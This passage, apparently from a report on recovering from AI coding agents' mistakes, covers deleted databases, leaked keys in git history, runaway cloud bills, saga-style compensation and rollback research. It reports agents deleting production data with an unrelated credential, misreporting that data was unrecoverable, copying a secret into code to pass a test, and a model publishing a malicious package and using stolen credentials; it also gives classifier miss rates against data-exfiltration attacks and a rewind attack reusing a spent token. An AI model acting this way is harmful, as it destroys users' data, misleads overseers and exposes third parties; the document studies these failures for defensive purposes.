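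They also disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token has full power over everything in the account. Abdelwahab answers that Railway already offered narrower tokens, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. As he describes them, though, the narrower tokens limit only where a program can act. A token for managing the live service's domains would still have needed access to production, so this limit might not have stopped it from deleting the volume there. To prevent that, Railway would need tokens that limit the type of action, which Crane asks for.

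Early and later reports differ on how much data PocketOS lost. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, wrote that three months of data were permanently gone, which was a fair reading of Crane's first post. Crane and Railway have since said that the data was recovered. Crane had consulted lawyers and had good reason to object if records were still missing, but instead thanked God for the recovery.

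"All their data" probably means everything up to the moment of deletion. The rental businesses had kept working over the weekend on the three-month-old copy, adding new bookings and re-entering old ones. PocketOS would then have had to combine two databases, with some reservations in both.

### Not knowing what could be restored

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Changed the structure inside the database | Deleted the disk that held the database |
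| Why it had access | One database served for testing and live use | It found a token with access to the whole account |
| First word on recovery | The agent said it was impossible | The hosting company could not say for over 30 hours |
| Who could restore the data | The customer | The hosting company |
| Time until recovery | About a day | About three days |

The data survived in both cases, but nobody responsible for it knew that during the emergency. Lemkin thought it was lost, and Crane didn't know whether it was. The second premise of the undo argument, that people can easily restore the affected state, holds only if they know how to restore it and know that it will work.

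Uncertainty about recovery also caused problems. Lemkin nearly gave up on records that he could restore himself. Crane had to choose between waiting for Railway and opening on Saturday with old data, and given what he knew, he reasonably chose to open. If he had known on Friday evening that a complete copy would arrive by Monday, he might have worked only on the bookings for those two days and avoided much of the rebuilding.

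The two recoveries also depended on the kind of deletion. In a later thread on Railway's forum, docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer asked for help after a `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE` command had removed all the tables from a children's education business's live database. The customer, who doesn't mention an agent, cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same. The reply was that PocketOS had lost a volume, which Railway's own safeguards cover, whereas this customer's volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. Railway could do nothing unless the customer had their own backups.

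Lemkin's loss was of this second type. On Railway, with no backups configured, he would probably have got the same reply. The PocketOS agent's action sounds more drastic, but the host happened to have prepared for that kind of deletion.

### When a backup counts as a safeguard

PocketOS had backups on Friday morning but could not use any recent ones that afternoon. The two cases suggest that a backup must meet four conditions before a team can rely on it to correct an agent's mistakes.

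#### Separate credentials

A password or token that can delete the live data should not be able to delete the backups. This rule applies the fourth premise of the undo argument, that the agent can't destroy the record, to data. At PocketOS one token could delete both, so the number of backups made no difference. On Replit the agent could run any command inside the database, but Neon kept the history in the underlying storage system, where database commands have no effect. The PocketOS token was in a file unrelated to the task, so a team should assume that an agent may use any credential on the computer where it works.

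#### Separate storage

A second copy adds much protection only if the same event is unlikely to destroy both. Suppose each of two copies has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If they share a volume and the main danger is that somebody deletes it, the chance is close to 1 in 100, barely better than having one copy. The copies need separate credentials as well as separate storage, because a single command can delete a backup on another continent if the same account controls it.

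#### Delayed deletion

If a deletion takes effect only after a waiting period, anyone who notices in time can cancel it. The delay has to apply to every way of deleting data. Railway's 48-hour delay covered deletions made in the dashboard but not those made through the API. The delay also has to be longer than *t*₁, the time until somebody notices. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so even with a 48-hour delay, a team that first checked the system on Monday morning would have been too late. Replit gives users seven days to recover a production database they have removed, which covers a weekend but not a two-week holiday.

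Delaying volume deletion does not protect against commands run inside the database, such as `DROP TABLE`, as the customer on Railway's forum discovered. To recover from those commands, the team needs regular backups or point-in-time recovery that goes back at least as long as the damage is likely to go unnoticed.

#### A practised restore

The other three conditions ensure that a good copy exists, but only a rehearsal shows that people can use it. Once a month, the shop's developer could load last night's backup into an empty database, compare the number of orders with the live table, open the shop's program against the copy and place a test order. She should also record how long this takes, because that is the *t*₂ she can promise her customers in an emergency. She may also discover that the backup is three months old, or that the only person with permission to restore it is on holiday.

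Tianzhou recommends checking the recovery path before giving an agent access to a database, and never relying on the agent to tell people whether their data is recoverable. Lemkin needed one recovery attempt to find out that the agent was wrong. Crane could not have rehearsed a restore, because the backup that saved PocketOS belonged to Railway and he didn't know it existed.

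## Leaked data and sent messages

Lemkin and Crane got their data back because a good copy had survived somewhere. After a leak, the developer still has all her files, but somebody else has them too, so restoring a backup would not help. To undo the leak, she would have to destroy every copy outside her control.

Suppose ten other people's computers hold copies of a file, and each copy independently has a 10% chance of still existing in a year. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A developer could therefore probably recover lost work from the copies, but somebody could probably also still read a leaked password in them. Even if every copy were deleted, people could still remember what they had read.

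Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for exact restoration. Backups and permissions can meet two of them. The third is that nobody outside has seen the change, and no preparation can meet it once an outsider has read the data.

Leaks are also easy to miss, because nothing stops working. Krebs on Security's *CISA Admin Leaked AWS GovCloud Keys on Github* (2026) describes how a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, exposed keys to a government cloud service. A researcher quoted in the article suspected that he was using GitHub to synchronise files between a work laptop and a home computer, because he had committed to the repository regularly since November 2025. If so, the repository worked as he wanted, and he had no reason to look for a problem.

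### A key in a public repository

Suppose a developer keeps her shop's code in a public GitHub repository, and an agent is fixing the shop's confirmation emails. A test fails because the program can't log in to the email service. The agent finds the service's API key in the `.env` file, which Git ignores, and copies it into `settings.py`, and the test passes. At 10:00 the agent pushes the change as commit K. The developer notices at 16:00, after two more commits have been added on top of it.

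```
A ← B ← K ← L ← M   (main, public)
```

#### Deleting the line

She asks the agent to remove the key, and it pushes a commit N that deletes it from `settings.py`. Anyone can still find the key in K by running `git log -p`, which shows the changes in every commit. N makes the key slightly easier to find, because its diff shows the key again as a deleted line.

Overwriting the file is a common response to a leaked secret. *Leaked and Still Live*, a study by Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding secrets in code, covers more than 22,000 working keys and passwords on the hosting services GitLab and Bitbucket. In 33% of the repositories with live secrets, somebody had overwritten the file but left the secret in the history.

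#### Rewriting the history

The developer can also use a tool such as `git filter-repo` to remove the key from K itself. Because each commit's ID depends on its contents and its parent's ID, this replaces K and every commit after it. She then has to force-push the new history.

According to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, the old commits may still be accessible in three kinds of places after that:

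- clones and forks (other people's copies on their own machines or on GitHub)
- cached views on GitHub, for anyone who has the commit's ID
- pull requests that refer to the commits

GitGuardian's *Demystifying GitHub Cached Views* explains that GitHub saves space by storing the commits of a repository and all its forks together, so a commit that disappears from one repository stays visible through the others. Deleting the whole repository may not help either. Truffle Security's *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* describes a large technology company that deleted a repository after committing a private key for an employee's account. The researcher who had reported the key could still open the commit through a fork.

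In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, the security researcher Brizinov examined commits that people had dropped from public repositories by force push since 2020. He found thousands of secrets that still worked, most often in `.env` files. One gave administrator access to every repository of Istio, an open-source networking project that many large companies use. The Istio team revoked it quickly after he reported it.

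Brizinov could also open a dropped commit from ten years earlier, and he infers that GitHub seems to keep such commits forever. GitHub's support staff can delete the cached views and run a cleanup on the server, but they do this only if replacing the leaked credentials would not remove the risk. An administrator can do the same on a company's own GitHub server, but GitHub warns that the cleanup there will not fully remove the data if any branch, tag, pull request or fork still refers to it.

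#### Why git's safeguards get in the way

Most of the features that protect lost work make a leaked secret harder to remove. When an agent's force push dropped a colleague's commit, a host that never deletes anything would have kept the commit, but it would also keep K. The colleague's clone could have saved the commit too, but a clone that contains K can put the key back. GitHub warns that this happens if a colleague with an old clone runs `git pull` and then `git push`.

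Git's commit IDs let a developer confirm that she has restored a project exactly, but they also show when somebody has rewritten the history. A colleague with an old clone can compare the two versions and quickly find what the developer removed. If the team has protected `main` against force pushes, somebody has to turn that protection off during the cleanup, and a mistaken force push could then overwrite everyone's recent work.

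Committing everything before an agent starts is the best protection for unfinished work, but it conflicts with GitHub's advice to avoid catch-all commands such as `git add .` and `git commit -a`, which can include files that nobody meant to share. A developer can avoid most of this conflict by making her safety commits on a local branch and choosing files individually before she pushes.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, went through nearly this whole sequence with his own data. He studies the names of software packages that language models invent, which an attacker could register and fill with malware. On 30 April 2026 he accidentally committed his list of invented names to a public repository. He deleted the file in August, but it stayed in the repository's history until he rewrote that history on 7 November. Someone else's fork still contains the list.

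He also checked whether the leak had led people to register the invented names. Within six months, people had registered about 1% of both the leaked names and the names he had never published. The leak was irreversible but may have done no harm. However, his 95% interval excludes only increases of more than 2.5 percentage points, so the leak could have tripled the registration rate without his detecting it.

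### Replacing the key

The developer should have replaced the key before doing anything to the repository. GitHub lists this as the first step and says it may be the only one she needs. Once the email service rejects the old key, the copies in K, the forks and the caches are useless. Replacing the key compensates for the leak unusually well, though it doesn't undo it, since the old key is still public.

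She has to decide whether to cancel the old key before or after replacing it. If she creates the new key and updates the shop first, customers get their emails without interruption, but strangers can use the old key for longer. For a key in a public repository, Truffle Security recommends cancelling first and accepting the interruption, which seems right unless an outage would be dangerous.

#### What happened before the replacement

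If she cancels the key at 16:20, strangers could have used it for six hours and twenty minutes. Truffle Security tested how quickly people try leaked keys by putting a key that reports any use in a public repository on each of three services. The GitHub key was used 43 times in the first hour and the GitLab key twice. Nobody used the Bitbucket key in 48 hours. One key per service is a tiny sample, and some of the users may have been security companies, but going by the GitHub result, six hours is a very long time to leave a leaked key active. Truffle Security advises developers to assume they have about five minutes to cancel one.

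Suppose somebody used the key at 10:10 to send 5,000 fraudulent emails in the shop's name and download the customers' addresses. Replacing the key at 16:20 would not recall the emails or delete the downloaded addresses. The developer needs the email service's logs to find out whether this happened, and if there are no logs she has to assume it might have.

Automation can greatly shorten the delay. Truffle Security built a workflow that scans each push to GitHub and revokes any working GitHub token it finds, which took 12 seconds in a demonstration. Automatic revocation works only if the company that issued the key lets programs revoke it. In many organisations, the developer who leaked a key does not have permission to revoke it.

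#### How many people replace their keys

The available studies suggest that many people don't replace leaked keys. Truffle Security reported the secrets it had found in autumn 2025 to their owners and to the companies that issued them. Six months later, 80.9% still worked, and 63.7% of the developers had made no attempt to fix the problem. These figures probably exaggerate how careless developers are in general. The scan included only keys that still worked when it reached them, so somebody who replaces a leaked key within an hour is unlikely to appear in the study.

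*Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of keys exposed on websites, found a similar pattern. In the two weeks after the researchers notified the owners, the number of working exposed keys fell about 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Owners removed keys from the pages more often than they revoked them. The researchers suggest that some owners think removal is enough, that some keys were harmless or out of use, and that others served several purposes and would have been hard to replace. The last explanation matters for agents because a team that gives each agent its own key can replace that key without interrupting anything else.

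### Leaks in AI-assisted commits

GitGuardian, another seller of secret-detection software, publishes the most detailed yearly figures. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. But commits grew by 43%, to about 1.94 billion, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The totals also depend heavily on how a company counts. GitHub counted more than 39 million secrets leaked on its service in 2024, while GitGuardian's figure for that year was about 21 million.

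GitGuardian found a leak rate of 3.2% for commits made with help from Claude Code, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. The 1.5% matches total secrets divided by total commits, so a commit with ten keys probably counts ten times.

A rate twice as high is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the agent caused the extra leaks. Projects built with agents may be newer and use more outside services, each with its own key, and an agent's commits may be larger. GitGuardian says that developers decide what to accept and push, so the leak still happens through a human workflow. That was a reasonable description of most work in 2025, but it fits auto mode less well because the agent can push ordinary commits without anybody reading them first.

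Checking for sensitive data before a push is more useful than cleaning up afterwards. GitHub's push protection rejects a push if it recognises a secret in it, and a developer can run a similar scan before each commit. These tools work best on keys with a recognisable format. They may miss a list of customers in a spreadsheet because it can look like test data.

### Customer records and source code

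Suppose the agent had committed a file with the names, addresses and medical notes of 200 real customers, because it needed realistic data for a test. The developer could not revoke these records as they could a key, which is useful only while a service accepts it. Anyone who had copied the file could still read and use the information in it.

| What leaked | What people can change | What they can't take back |
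|---|---|---|
| A key to an online service | The service can reject the key | Anything somebody did with it earlier |
| A card number | The bank can issue a new card | Some of the earlier purchases |
| A key that decrypts backups | The team can encrypt new backups with a new key | Any old backup that somebody has already copied |
| Source code | The team can replace keys in it and fix known weaknesses | The design and everything else in the code |
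| An address or a medical note | Almost nothing | The information |

The third row is an exception to the advice to replace keys. A stranger who has both the old key and a copy of an old backup can unlock that backup indefinitely, whatever the company does to its own systems.

GitHub's support staff make the same distinction. They will help to remove customer records, because no new credential would make them harmless, but normally won't help with a key that the owner could replace. Rewriting the history is therefore well worth the trouble for the customer file, though hardly for a cancelled key, because it greatly reduces the number of people who will find the file later. It doesn't remove copies that people already have, and GitHub won't give the developer contact details for the owners of forks. The company can also warn the 200 customers, which may prevent some fraud but does not make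 their medical notes private again.

### A report that almost became public

An agent can also leak a file by sending it to the wrong place. Anthropic describes a case from its own use of Claude Code in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

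Trying a second location is a sensible response to a failed upload, and many programmers would do the same. The mistake was about who could read the second location. If the upload had succeeded, git could not have undone it. Deleting the page later would have kept the report only from people who hadn't opened it yet. Anthropic doesn't reveal what was in the report, so the harm might have been small, but only a check before publication could have fully prevented it.

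A user can authorise a force push, but Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets somewhere external. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The classifier also looks up whether the destination of a push or pull request is public, private or trusted. This matters because the same commit can be routine in a team's private repository and a serious leak in a public one.

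The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks, including attempts to send data out. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a repository was public. The 7% applies only to these attacks. A team might accept a similar miss rate for bad edits, which it can revert, but should be much less comfortable with it for leaks.

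### A package that ran on 15 systems

Published software can do harm faster than a published document because other people's computers often download and run it automatically. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, during a test of its hacking skills. The model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test's configuration had given it access.

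The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model obtained and used that company's credentials. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. The removal was quick compared with typical responses to leaked keys, but it only prevented further downloads. Like the developer with the leaked email key, the security company could replace its credentials, but this would not undo what had already happened.

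Anthropic discovered the incident later, in a review of old test records that found three cases. By the time of its report, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had believed the 15 systems were part of a simulation. It later called that claim too strong, because the model had disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real.

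This was a hacking exercise, so it is little evidence of how often a coding agent would publish something harmful in ordinary work. But an honest mistake would be just as hard to take back. Suppose an agent releases version 2.4.0 of a popular library with a bug that erases its users' settings. Even if the maintainer withdraws it within the hour and releases a corrected version, anyone who has already run 2.4.0 has lost their settings, and the maintainer may have no way to find out who they are.

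### Sent messages

Coding agents can also email customers, comment on issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and requests) or ask colleagues to review pull requests. The sender can often delete or correct these messages, but someone may already have read them. Deleting an issue comment, for example, does not remove the notification emails already sent to subscribers, which contain its text. Some email programs have an "undo" button that works for a few seconds after the user clicks send, because the program waits that long before sending the message.

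Correcting a mistaken message is usually enough if the correction reaches every reader before they act on the message. If an agent asks the wrong colleague for a review, she loses a few minutes and the developer can withdraw the request. If the agent comments that a bug is fixed when it isn't, a second comment corrects the mistake, unless a reader has already released software that depends on the fix.

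Suppose an agent misreads a date and emails 400 customers at 9:00 to say their subscriptions end on Friday. The company sends a correction at 11:00. Apart from some confusion, this resolves the problem for the 370 customers who have not acted on the first email. The other 30 have already signed up with a competitor, and the correction does not cancel their new contracts. The company can offer them a discount to return, and some will take it. Sending the correction an hour earlier would probably have helped more than a generous discount.

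A correction doesn't help when the message was accurate but confidential. If the agent sends one customer's invoice to another, an apology leaves the second customer knowing what the first one bought. Messages can also leak passwords and keys. GitGuardian reports that about 28% of the secret leaks it tracks begin outside repositories, in chat and issue-tracking tools such as Slack and Jira, and that these are more likely to be critical than leaks found only in code. People often paste a password into a message because somebody needs access urgently. An agent could leak a key by attaching a complete error log to a ticket. The team should then replace the key as it would after a public commit, even if somebody deletes the ticket within a minute.

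## Spent money and compensating actions

Money that an agent spends by mistake is usually easier to recover than a leaked file, because the seller can pay it back. But the seller may refuse, and many bills keep growing until somebody notices them.

A coding task can run up costs in several ways:

- An agent that wants a faster machine for its tests can rent one from a cloud provider with a single command. The provider charges until somebody shuts the machine down, even if it is idle.
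- Many programs use outside services that charge for each request, such as text messages or address lookups. A faulty loop can make 100,000 requests in an afternoon.
- The agent's own language model costs money. If the agent keeps retrying a test it can't fix, its user pays for every attempt.
- An agent with access to a stored card can buy a domain name, a software licence or a subscription.

A person can approve the price of a one-off purchase beforehand. The other costs depend on how long the agent or the machine runs, so approving the first command doesn't limit the total.

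### A hypothetical weekend bill

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up the image search in her shop. At 17:00 on Friday the agent rents eight GPU machines at $12 an hour each to compare several versions. It finds a good one, commits it and reports that the task is complete, but leaves the machines running. The developer reads the diff, finds nothing wrong and goes home.

By 9:00 on Monday the machines have run for 64 hours at $96 an hour, and she owes $6,144. The provider sent a warning when the bill passed $1,000, but that was at about 3:25 on Saturday morning. Reverting the commit would slow the search down again without reducing the bill.

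Shutting the machines down takes a minute, so nearly all of the cost comes from the 64 hours before she noticed. An automatic limit would have prevented most of that cost.

| Arrangement | Bill on Monday morning |
|---|---|
| No limit, or an email alert that nobody reads | $6,144 |
| At most two machines at a time | $1,536 |
| Automatic shutdown after four hours | $384 |

These limits hold only if the agent's credentials don't let it change them. The provider probably doesn't owe her a refund, because it delivered the machines her account ordered, though it might credit part of the bill out of goodwill.

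### How a saga works

Many tasks have several outside effects that depend on each other. A database transaction could group them only if every system took part, and long transactions slow down everyone else. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called the saga, as Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*.

A saga splits a long task into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ. Each step is a short transaction with its own compensating step, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, which offsets its effects. If the step after *T*ₖ fails, the program runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

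*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ, *C*ₖ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If the first step opens a customer account and the second charges it, closing the account first might make the refund impossible.

Suppose an agent is setting up a new customer for a web-hosting company. It creates a server, charges the customer's card $200 and emails a receipt. Then it tries to register the domain name the customer chose, but somebody else has just bought it. The saga now runs backwards:

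| Completed step | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Send a receipt | Send a correction | Two emails, and whatever the customer did after reading the first |
| 2. Charge $200 | Refund $200 | Both entries on the statement, a few days without the money, and perhaps a processing fee |
| 1. Create a server | Delete the server | The rent for the minutes it ran |

The company can avoid most of this by changing the order. If the agent sends the receipt last, a failure at the domain step leaves no email to correct. If it reserves the $200 on the card and collects the money only after registering the domain, it can release the reservation instead of making a refund. Compensation can also fail, for example if the customer has closed the card, and a person then has to resolve the problem.

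### Building the saga from a log

A programmer who writes a saga needs to know the steps in advance, but an agent chooses them as it goes. Perera and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company WSO2, therefore built RAC to work out the compensations from a log of what the agent actually did. It records every tool call as pending before the call runs, then adds the result. When a call fails, RAC does the following:

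1. It retries the call if the error looks temporary.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model to find another tool for the job.
3. If that fails too, it goes through the log from the newest action to the oldest and runs a compensating tool for each.
4. It adds a summary to the agent's context, so that the agent knows what RAC has undone.

For this to work, RAC needs `cancel_flight` specified as the compensating action for `book_flight`, with the booking reference as a required input. Developers can declare such pairs, or RAC can use a language model to find them, as it did in most of the tests.

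#### Test results

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on simulated customer-service requests and on planning problems, mostly with Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash. RAC succeeded in 97% of runs on airline requests, compared with 82% for an ordinary agent, and in 99% of runs on telecom requests, compared with 45%. The benchmark also counts a run as a success if the agent declines the task and leaves no side effects.

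SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole saga before starting, had nearly the same success rates as RAC. RAC's main advantage was that it ran faster and used fewer tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for), by a factor of 1.5 to 8 or more on complex problems. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it, so the comparison partly depends on their repairs.

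In the test most relevant to spending, the agent had to book flights for three people one at a time. The system always rejected the third booking, so the agent should have cancelled the first two. Ordinary agents failed in all three runs, SagaLLM succeeded once and RAC twice. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all three systems failed every run. Three runs are too few to show which system is better, but the failures show that RAC can't guarantee success.

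RAC's reported count for the group booking was 15 compensations, although a clean run needs only two. The agent may have kept rebooking after each rollback, which would cost money with an airline that charges for cancellations. With its limits removed, SagaLLM used 5 million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations on an unsolvable scheduling problem before giving up. A recovery system therefore needs a spending limit too.

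#### Effects that RAC misses

If RAC can't find a compensating tool, it treats the action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless actions, such as printing text on a screen, have no opposite, and stopping with an error every time would make the system unusable. But the rule also applies to emails, which can't be unsent. In the hosting example, RAC could refund the card and delete the server while the customer still had a receipt for a cancelled order. Perera and colleagues suggest letting the user decide in such cases, which would be safer.

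Another weakness of the published pseudocode is that the first failed compensation ends the rollback and returns an error. If the refund failed, RAC would never shut down the server, and the company would keep paying for it. Compensations that don't depend on the failed one should still run.

### Undoing a failed cloud repair

*STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a system for repairing cloud services in which separate agents detect a failure, diagnose it and try a repair. If the repair fails, an undo agent can undo the executed actions from a stack, newest first, so that the system can try something else from a known state. The aim is that a failed repair should not leave the service worse off than before, a property the paper calls Transactional No-Regression.

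STRATUS was tested on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two sets of benchmark problems for agents that maintain cloud services. Its success rate at fixing failures was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents, across several models. The comparison was between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the undo agent contributed, although *STRATUS* also reports that the no-regression property improves repairs.

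The undo agent can reverse a change to a service's settings, but it can't bring back the customers who gave up while the bad setting was live. If the failed repair involved renting ten extra machines, the agent can shut them down but can't recover the rent. The evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, so more real-world evidence would help.

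### Rewinding the agent and its files together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to go back to an earlier state. The system saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and the project folder at each decision the model makes. When the agent is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the context and files, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

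AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8% on MettleBench, a set of 82 long engineering tasks that the researchers adapted from existing benchmarks. In one task, tested with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the agent had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue some image files without altering six deliberately malformed ones. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. Without AgentRewind, the agent made new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals, so it failed. With AgentRewind, it returned to the point just before the mistake, kept its finished repairs and passed.

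The researchers also tested the system with parts switched off. When a rewind restored the agent's context but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for an agent that never rewound. Restoring an agent's context without undoing its changes to the environment can therefore be worse than letting it carry on.

The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed. Success there rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Rewinding probably helps most on tasks like those in MettleBench, where requirements depend on each other and one bad command can spoil earlier work.

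AgentRewind restores only the project folder, so it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. It doesn't repeat a payment made before the chosen checkpoint, because it reloads the earlier results from a log instead of running the actions again. A payment made after the checkpoint is riskier, because it still stands but no longer appears in the restored context, so the agent's note may be the only reminder of it.

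Such notes can also mislead. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, criticise AgentRewind for not explicitly tracking which information is still valid after a rewind. For example, if the rewind restores the old settings file, the note "I have updated the settings file" is no longer true. "I have paid the supplier" is still true, and an agent that treated the payment as undone would pay the supplier again.

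### A restored agent that pays twice

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *ACRFence*. Payment services often guard against duplicate charges by asking for a unique reference with each request. If an ordinary program saves its reference and reuses it on a retry, the service recognises the repeat and doesn't charge again. A language model may write a new reference each time, so the service may treat the retry as a new payment and charge again.

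In one example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a payment reference and the bank transfers the money. The agent then contacts a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt, and a malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now has no memory of the payment, so it makes up a second reference, and the bank sends another $500. Both payments look legitimate in the bank's records. Bob could cause the crash deliberately and repeatedly.

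The researchers ran a version of this with Claude Code's interface, the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one. They placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the result shows that a restore can cause a double payment but not how often that happens. They also found user reports or warnings about repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks and products they examined, including repeated charges in n8n and resent emails in CrewAI.

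Rewinding an agent can also restore a permission it has already used. In one simulated scenario, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and gives the agent a single-use token. After the deletion, an employee rewinds the agent to when it still held the unused token and tells it to delete another customer's data. The service accepted the token again in both trials where it checked only that the token was genuine. When the service kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

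#### Recording what has already happened

The solution that Zheng and colleagues propose is a log of irreversible actions, which a program between the agent and its tools would keep. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log:

- If the request is essentially the same as an earlier one, the program returns the recorded answer without contacting the bank.
- If it differs in substance, for example because it has a new recipient, the program blocks it until somebody confirms that the agent is now following a different plan.
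- If it reuses a spent token, the program warns the agent first.

The log helps because it records that the payment went through, a fact the restored agent has lost. It has to be stored outside the checkpoint, or the restore would erase it too.

The timing of log entries also matters. If the program writes an entry only after a payment, and it crashes between the two, the log has no record of the payment. It is better to write "about to pay $500, reference 7F3" before sending the request, and "paid" once the bank confirms. If the restored agent finds "paid", it can move on. If it finds only "about to pay", it can ask the bank whether reference 7F3 went through. Ordinary code should create the reference, so that a retry uses the same one and the bank's own check works again.

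Zheng and colleagues have not yet built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misclassify a request. For example, it might treat a genuine second order of the same item as a repeat and never send it. That would usually do less harm than paying twice, but the agent would continue as if it had placed the order.

According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which tests how five agent frameworks behave after an interruption, a system called Crab already provides similar protection by returning saved responses so that a restored agent doesn't repeat completed actions.

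### How rarely systems undo outside effects

Few systems can undo effects such as payments. The survey *Always-On Agents* identifies rollback as the rarest capability, finding some form of it in only 27 of the 435 works it covers, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include works that only revert a stored fact, and the survey does not separately count those that undo outside effects. Its figures are estimates, since two coders working separately agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had marked as having rollback.

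That survey mostly covers research papers. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked at 26 coding-agent products and 12 other systems for running agents, and found none that compensates for the outside effects of an agent's actions. Two of them, Langflow and Letta, clean up their own records when a later step fails. He also studied 12 research systems, three of which had tested compensation, but he found no public report of anyone using it in real work. He is one of the researchers behind RAC, so he has an interest in pointing out this gap, though anyone can check his sources.

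He also collected 128 public reports of people using any kind of recovery feature in real work. The run recovered fully in 19 cases, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, with 10 unclear. Most of the reports are complaints on GitHub, which people seldom file when undo works, so these counts don't give a failure rate. Rollback succeeded fully in only 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint in 1 of 27. Logs led to full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and never failed outright, because a record of what the agent had done let people find the problem and repair it themselves.

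## Testing whether declared undo steps work

Most public reports about rollback are complaints that it failed, so they can't show which undo steps are reliable. Researchers have tested some of these steps under controlled conditions. The tests build on the idea of measuring how much an action makes unreachable, which is older than coding agents.

### Penalising an agent for closing off options

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tried to train agents not to damage things their reward doesn't cover. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly loses nothing by breaking a vase on the way. They therefore subtracted a penalty, β × *d*, from the reward at every step, where *d* measures how many options the agent has closed off and β sets how much that matters. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase but still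 breaks eggs when its job is to make an omelette.

Their measure of *d*, called relative reachability, is

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

- *s* is the current state, after the agent's action.
- *b* is the baseline, a state to compare it with, such as how things would be if the agent had done nothing.
- *x* runs through all *N* possible states, and Σ adds up the results.
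- *R*(*s*; *x*) expresses how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if there is no way to get there. If the quickest route takes *k* steps, it is γᵏ, where γ is a number such as 0.9 that makes longer routes count for less.
- The max(…, 0) counts only losses, so easier access to one state can't make up for losing another.

Suppose a file can be in use, in the trash or erased. An agent can move it between the first two states in one step and can erase it from either in one step, but nobody can bring back an erased file. With γ = 0.9, the values of *R* are:

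| To reach | From "in use" (baseline) | From "in the trash" | From "erased" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| In the trash | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Erased | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The agent's penalty for moving the file to the trash is (0.1 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. The penalty for erasing it is (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.63.

A simpler penalty, 1 − *R*(*s*; *b*), measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline. It also distinguishes moving photographs to the trash (0.1) from erasing them (1), but it reaches its maximum after one irreversible action. If an agent had already erased one photograph, its penalty would not increase if it erased the other 99.

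Relative reachability corrects this only partly. If each photograph either exists or is gone for good, and γ is 1, erasing *k* of them makes a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of all states unreachable. The penalty is 0.5 for one photograph and 0.999 for ten, so it barely rises after that. The penalty is also the same for a family photograph as for a scratch file. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving valuable states more weight, but someone would have to choose or learn the weights.

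#### The choice of baseline

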